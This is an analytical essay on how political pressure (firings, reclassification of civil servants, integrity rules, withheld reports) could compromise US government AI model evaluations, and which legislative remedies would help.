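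The bureau revises its monthly estimates because many employers answer its survey late. The revisions that day were unusually large, and it was fair to ask whether the survey needed repair. But a commissioner has little opportunity to rig the figures. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, said that commissioners see the numbers only after staff have finished them, and he called the dismissal groundless. Two days later, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett gave a different reason for it, saying the president wanted "his own people there" to make the data more reliable.

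The bureau continued to report weak job figures. In September, under an acting commissioner from the career staff, it reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June to a loss of 13,000, the first monthly fall since 2020. A few days later it estimated that the country had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had previously reported. The White House readily publicised that revision, since most of the missing growth belonged to Biden's last year in office. It had less reason to welcome the bureau's December report that 105,000 jobs had been lost in October. The bureau never published an unemployment rate for that October because a government shutdown had stopped the household survey.

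McEntarfer's four-year term did not protect her, because the law that sets the term also lets the president end it early. The bureau's routine probably did more to protect the figures. The bureau announces release dates far in advance, publishes its methods and spreads the work among many career staff, so outsiders would quickly notice a missing report or an odd result. E.J. Antoni, Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer, had suggested suspending the monthly report until the data improved, which would have broken that routine. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September.

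CAISSI has no such routine, so its readers have much less chance of noticing that a report is missing.

### The memo on Venezuela

In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport Venezuelans whom his administration accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. The law requires a war or an invasion by a foreign nation or government, and Trump declared that Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela was directing the gang. On 7 April the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the US intelligence agencies, concluded in a classified memo that Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

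Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, had tried to change the memo four days before the council finished it. In an email that the New York Times later reported, he wrote that "we need to do some rewriting" so that it would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or Trump. The council kept its main conclusion. No comparable email about an AI evaluation has become public.

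The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a campaign group, obtained a redacted copy of the memo through a public records request and released it in early May. About a week later, Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, but its statement did not identify any error in the memo. The memo probably contributed to the dismissals, given their timing and Kent's email. It may not have been the only reason, because officials also accused the two of political bias more generally.

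The council's later assessments are classified, so the public can't tell whether they became softer. The public learned only through leaks and a successful records request that intelligence analysts had contradicted the president. If Kent had persuaded the analysts to reverse their conclusion before the leaks, there might have been no contradiction to discover.

The National Security Agency's tests of AI models' cyber abilities, which Trump ordered in June 2026, are also classified. If an official softened a result, no outside readers would be able to notice.

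### What a government tester can rely on

Most career officials who have finished their probation can appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that can reinstate them. The agency must show that it dismissed them for their conduct or performance. Newer staff generally have no such right, which is why the plan to dismiss probationary employees in February 2025 alarmed staff at the recently founded AI institute.

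The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which NIST cites in its scientific integrity policy, gives separate protection to testers who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or serious dangers to public health or safety. It also protects those who report censorship of research and technical information, but only if the censorship would itself cause one of those harms. Hiding a finding that a model gives working advice on nerve agents would probably meet that condition, but delaying an ordinary capability report for three months might not.

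Legal protection also depends on whom an evaluator tells. Staff can take almost anything to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that investigates reprisals against whistleblowers. They are not protected if they give a journalist information that is classified or that a statute specifically bars from release. The second category probably includes developers' trade secrets, so much of what an AI evaluator knows falls under these exceptions. Employees of the NSA and other intelligence agencies are outside the ordinary whistleblower law and rely on a weaker separate system.

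These protections also depend on officials a president can remove. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in his first week back in office, and the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025. The appeals board then spent about six months of that year without enough members to decide cases.

Leaks exposed the Bush-era climate edits and Paul Alexander's demands to the CDC. The administration has moved to make leaking riskier. In spring 2026 it set out plans for all federal workers to sign nondisclosure agreements covering "confidential" information, according to AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026). These agreements can't lawfully cancel whistleblower rights, but workers who are unsure what counts as confidential may stay silent.

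### Eight thousand workers without appeal rights

On 3 June 2026, the day after his order on AI testing, Trump moved about 8,000 career officials into a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career. They became at-will employees, whom an agency can dismiss without the usual procedure. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) explains that they can no longer appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board against a suspension, demotion or dismissal. According to Defense One (2026), their own agency's general counsel, rather than the Office of Special Counsel, now reviews their whistleblower complaints, so a complaint about an agency's leaders would go to a lawyer who works for those leaders.

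Some NIST posts are covered. The appendix to the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists four NIST job descriptions, all for policy advisers:

- two for senior policy advisers
- one for a supervisory policy adviser
- one for a supervisory senior policy adviser

The list doesn't give the offices where these people work or the number of people who share each description, so it doesn't show whether any of them belong to the AI centre. It includes no NIST scientists or engineers. The people who test models therefore kept any appeal rights they had, but an adviser who helps decide what to do with the results may have lost theirs. Moving such an adviser to another office would not restore those rights, because under the order, a job stays in the category after a reorganisation.

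Some scientists at other agencies were moved to Schedule Policy/Career. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, the law professor Bednar (2026) counted more than 4,800 affected positions at 54 agencies, including epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists at the CDC. He could not tell what policy work some of these people did. The administration had first estimated that about 50,000 employees would move, and Bednar expects further rounds. He suspects that officials began with supervisors because judges are more likely to accept that a supervisor makes policy. Several unions and campaign groups have sued, partly on the ground that the government must give employees notice and a hearing before taking away job protection they already hold.

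The administration defends the change on grounds of democratic accountability. It argues that a president relies on officials to carry out the programme people voted for, and that officials who shape policy but can't be removed answer to nobody the voters chose. In the order, the White House cited surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could do so for seriously poor performance. It also promised that agencies would still fill the posts on merit, and set up a separate bonus pool for the people in them.

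The argument for easier dismissal has some merit. If a manager at NIST buried the Arlington red-teaming report to avoid trouble, easier dismissal would let a later administration remove that manager. The surveys also point to a real problem, although they measure supervisors' beliefs, not how often removals fail.

But an agency that doesn't have to prove poor performance can also dismiss someone for accurate work. Max Stier of the Partnership for Public Service, a group that promotes effective government, warned in Bloomberg's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) that the category could be used to install "political supporters" in place of experts who put the law first. The accountability argument is also weaker for a measurement than for a policy. A president needs officials who will carry out his AI strategy, but he doesn't need a particular score on a hacking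 test, and voters didn't choose one when they elected him.

### Who may judge misconduct

A scientific integrity policy is supposed to protect findings no matter who holds the job. NIST's *Scientific Integrity* (2019) applies to all the agency's employees and associates who do scientific work, which would include the AI centre's testers. Trump changed the rules this policy must follow on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*.

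Much of the order is conventional good practice. Trump asked for science that is reproducible, open about error, willing to accept negative results and subject to unbiased peer review. He argued that earlier administrations had failed at this and gave examples. Under Biden, the CDC had accepted a teachers' union's edits to its advice on reopening schools. A fisheries agency had defended restrictions on lobster fishing with a worst-case projection for whales that it thought was very likely wrong, and a court overturned the agency's opinion. These are fair complaints, and the first shows that outside groups, as well as politicians, can put pressure on government scientists.

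The order's enforcement provisions are more troubling. Each agency must put a "senior appointee" in charge of judging alleged violations. The order defines this as someone the president appointed, someone filling such a post, or a senior executive from outside the career service. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and can refer staff for discipline. Agencies may consult scientists about how to set up the process but don't have to. They can't use any other process unless a law requires it.

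After Hurricane Dorian, NOAA asked an outside academy to judge its acting head, and the academy found against him. Under the 2025 order, a political appointee would direct such an inquiry. The appointee might be a colleague of the person accused, and could ask an outside panel for help but would not have to.

FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objected that the order contains nothing to prevent political interference before findings are published. That is mostly right, though the order does tell agencies to protect staff from attempts to deter "alternative scientific opinions", and its definition of misconduct includes omitting results so that the research record is inaccurate. Under that definition, it might be misconduct for an official to delete a failed safeguard test from a technical report,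 but probably not to change "will" to "may" in a summary, as Philip Cooney did.

Trump also discouraged agencies from basing decisions on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. AI evaluators deliberately study unlikely events. They switch off a model's safeguards to see the worst it can do, and test whether it can copy itself, which no model has done in the real world. A hostile appointee could cite the order against such tests, though a fair-minded one would see their point.

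The Commerce Department has put Trump's order into its own rules, and in August 2025 it sent the White House the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025). Under the department's integrity order, the secretary chooses the official who oversees the rules, and that official reports to the deputy secretary. NIST may have its own policy only if that policy does not conflict with the department's order or Trump's. A NIST tester who thought Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's office had softened a report would therefore be relying on an official Lutnick had chosen.

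Trump's order also requires agency heads to release the data, analyses and conclusions behind scientific information that is likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. A finding by the AI centre that a popular model is easy to hijack could well meet that test. Read on its own, this requirement is hard to reconcile with the reported instruction of June 2026 to stop publishing model assessments.

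The order's exceptions are broad enough to remove the conflict. Agencies can withhold information to protect national security or business secrets. For work connected with national security, the order applies only as far as the agency head decides in his "sole and exclusive discretion". Since most of CAISI's testing concerns cyberattacks and weapons, Lutnick could exempt it without giving a reason. No public record shows whether he has.

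### The bills in Congress

No law establishes the AI centre, so a commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it. The bipartisan *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would establish in law a Center for AI Security and Innovation, also abbreviated CAISI, inside NIST. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with one Democratic and three Republican colleagues, according to the House's record of the bill. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none a week later.

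Transformer argued that putting the centre into law would help to insulate it from political influence. In the June text, this protection is clearest in the centre's remit. The director would have a legal duty to evaluate frontier systems made in the United States as well as those of foreign adversaries, so a secretary could not openly limit the centre to Chinese models. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council and would be included in White House discussions of AI policy. The bill lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as examples of the risks to study, but does not mention bias.

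It would do much less to protect the publication of evaluations. The director "may" release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so withholding one would remain legal. The commerce secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, with no fixed term and no limit on removal. The White House could still ask Lutnick to replace a director with someone more willing to withhold a report.

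One clause could even make publication harder, because it would bar the centre from releasing information a developer had shared unless the developer agreed. This restriction is reasonable for trade secrets, and companies might refuse to take part without it. But a company could argue that a test result counts as its information because it supplied the model. The clause might also weaken protection for whistleblowers who go to the press, since a statute would then forbid the disclosure. Congress could avoid both problems by adding that the centre's own findings do not belong to the developer.

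The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money. It would expire after five years. Some lawmakers wanted more money, but a House rule capped the amount, according to Transformer. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee put the question off.

The larger proposal came first, on 2 June, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years and give it many more duties, including work on tools for detecting and labelling AI-generated content, which NIST had removed from its partners' tasks in 2025. The commerce secretary would again appoint the director, and the draft sets no term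 for the job. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which lost it most Democrats' support, so its sponsors began to pursue parts of it separately.

One of those pieces is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits. The largest would also have to hire a licensed private body, called an independent verification organisation, to assess how they handle catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then restrict the model, but would have to state the reasons,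 defend the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and send a copy to Congress. None of these steps took place when the department forced Anthropic's models offline in June.

The FRONTIER Act does not mention the existing centre. It would give the work to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that the bill gives the office no budget or hiring powers, and that other under secretaries of commerce need Senate confirmation. It also said that Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, had recently left.

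None of these proposals seems close to becoming law. Transformer wrote in July that the Great American AI Act had not been introduced and had little chance in this Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

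### Which remedy would block which route

The six routes of pressure call for different remedies, and some popular ones protect against less than they seem to.

| Remedy | Route it would obstruct | What would get around it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Narrowing the remit | Replacing the director; choosing not to publish |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Narrowing the remit; cutting money | Replacing the director; Congress not providing the money |
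| Duty to publish | Withholding | A broad security exemption; softening the text first |
| Fixed term for the director | Replacing leaders | Early removal; leaving the job empty |
| Independent testing bodies | Withholding and rewriting by officials | Pressure through licences, contracts or developers |

A duty to publish would do the most to address the best-documented problem, since the clearest cases in American AI testing involve unpublished reports. To work, the duty would need to cover the list of tests as well as the results. If the centre had, say, 90 days to name each released model it had tested and either publish a summary or give Congress a written reason for not doing so, readers would know what was missing. The centre could add unreleased models to the list when they were released. Officials could still overuse a security exemption, but they would have to sign their names to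 it each time.

Such a duty might lead some developers to refuse testing, since they take part voluntarily and every bad result would become public. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the centre delay publication until the developer had fixed a flaw, as security researchers often do. UK AISI publishes critical results about companies, and they mostly continue to cooperate, which suggests the risk is tolerable. However, Anthropic's refusal to hand over Mythos 5.1 shows that access is never certain.

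A fixed term would protect a director only if the law also limited the reasons for removal. The White House removed Collin Burns, who had no fixed term, after four days, but McEntarfer lost her job despite having one. Courts might strike down such a limit. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh cite recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, as new limits on the independence of federal agencies. A president could also leave the post empty, as Trump has since July.

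Garcia and Siegel Singh would therefore move the testing outside government. They propose a federal clearinghouse that accredits private auditors, pays them with fees from companies that opt in, and assigns an auditor to each job so that developers cannot pick a friendly one. This deals well with pressure from companies but less well with pressure from politicians, who would oversee the clearinghouse and could influence which auditors keep their accreditation. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because a political appointee would license the verifiers. Still, an official would find it harder to quietly pressure several private auditors than one small office in his own department.

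A second proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), concerns the NSA's classified tests. In it, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. She wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments, because they have secure buildings, suitable staff and no financial dependence on AI developers. But these centres depend on the Defense Department and their findings would stay secret, so their checks would catch technical mistakes better than political ones.

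Rewriting is harder to prevent by law, because editors need to change drafts. Congress could at least preserve the evidence by requiring testers to file a dated copy of their draft with the inspector general before anyone outside the centre comments on it. Investigators could then compare the versions, as they could with Cooney's edits but not with the Dorian statement, because its drafter typed over the earlier text.

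When evaluators censor themselves, there is no uncensored draft to compare with the published report. They are less likely to weaken a finding if they can appeal against dismissal, if they can complain to someone their superiors did not choose, and if their work is published on a set schedule without anyone's approval. Testers at CAISI may still be able to appeal against dismissal. The Commerce Department's integrity rules do not give them an independent person to complain to, and no bill now before Congress would guarantee publication without approval.
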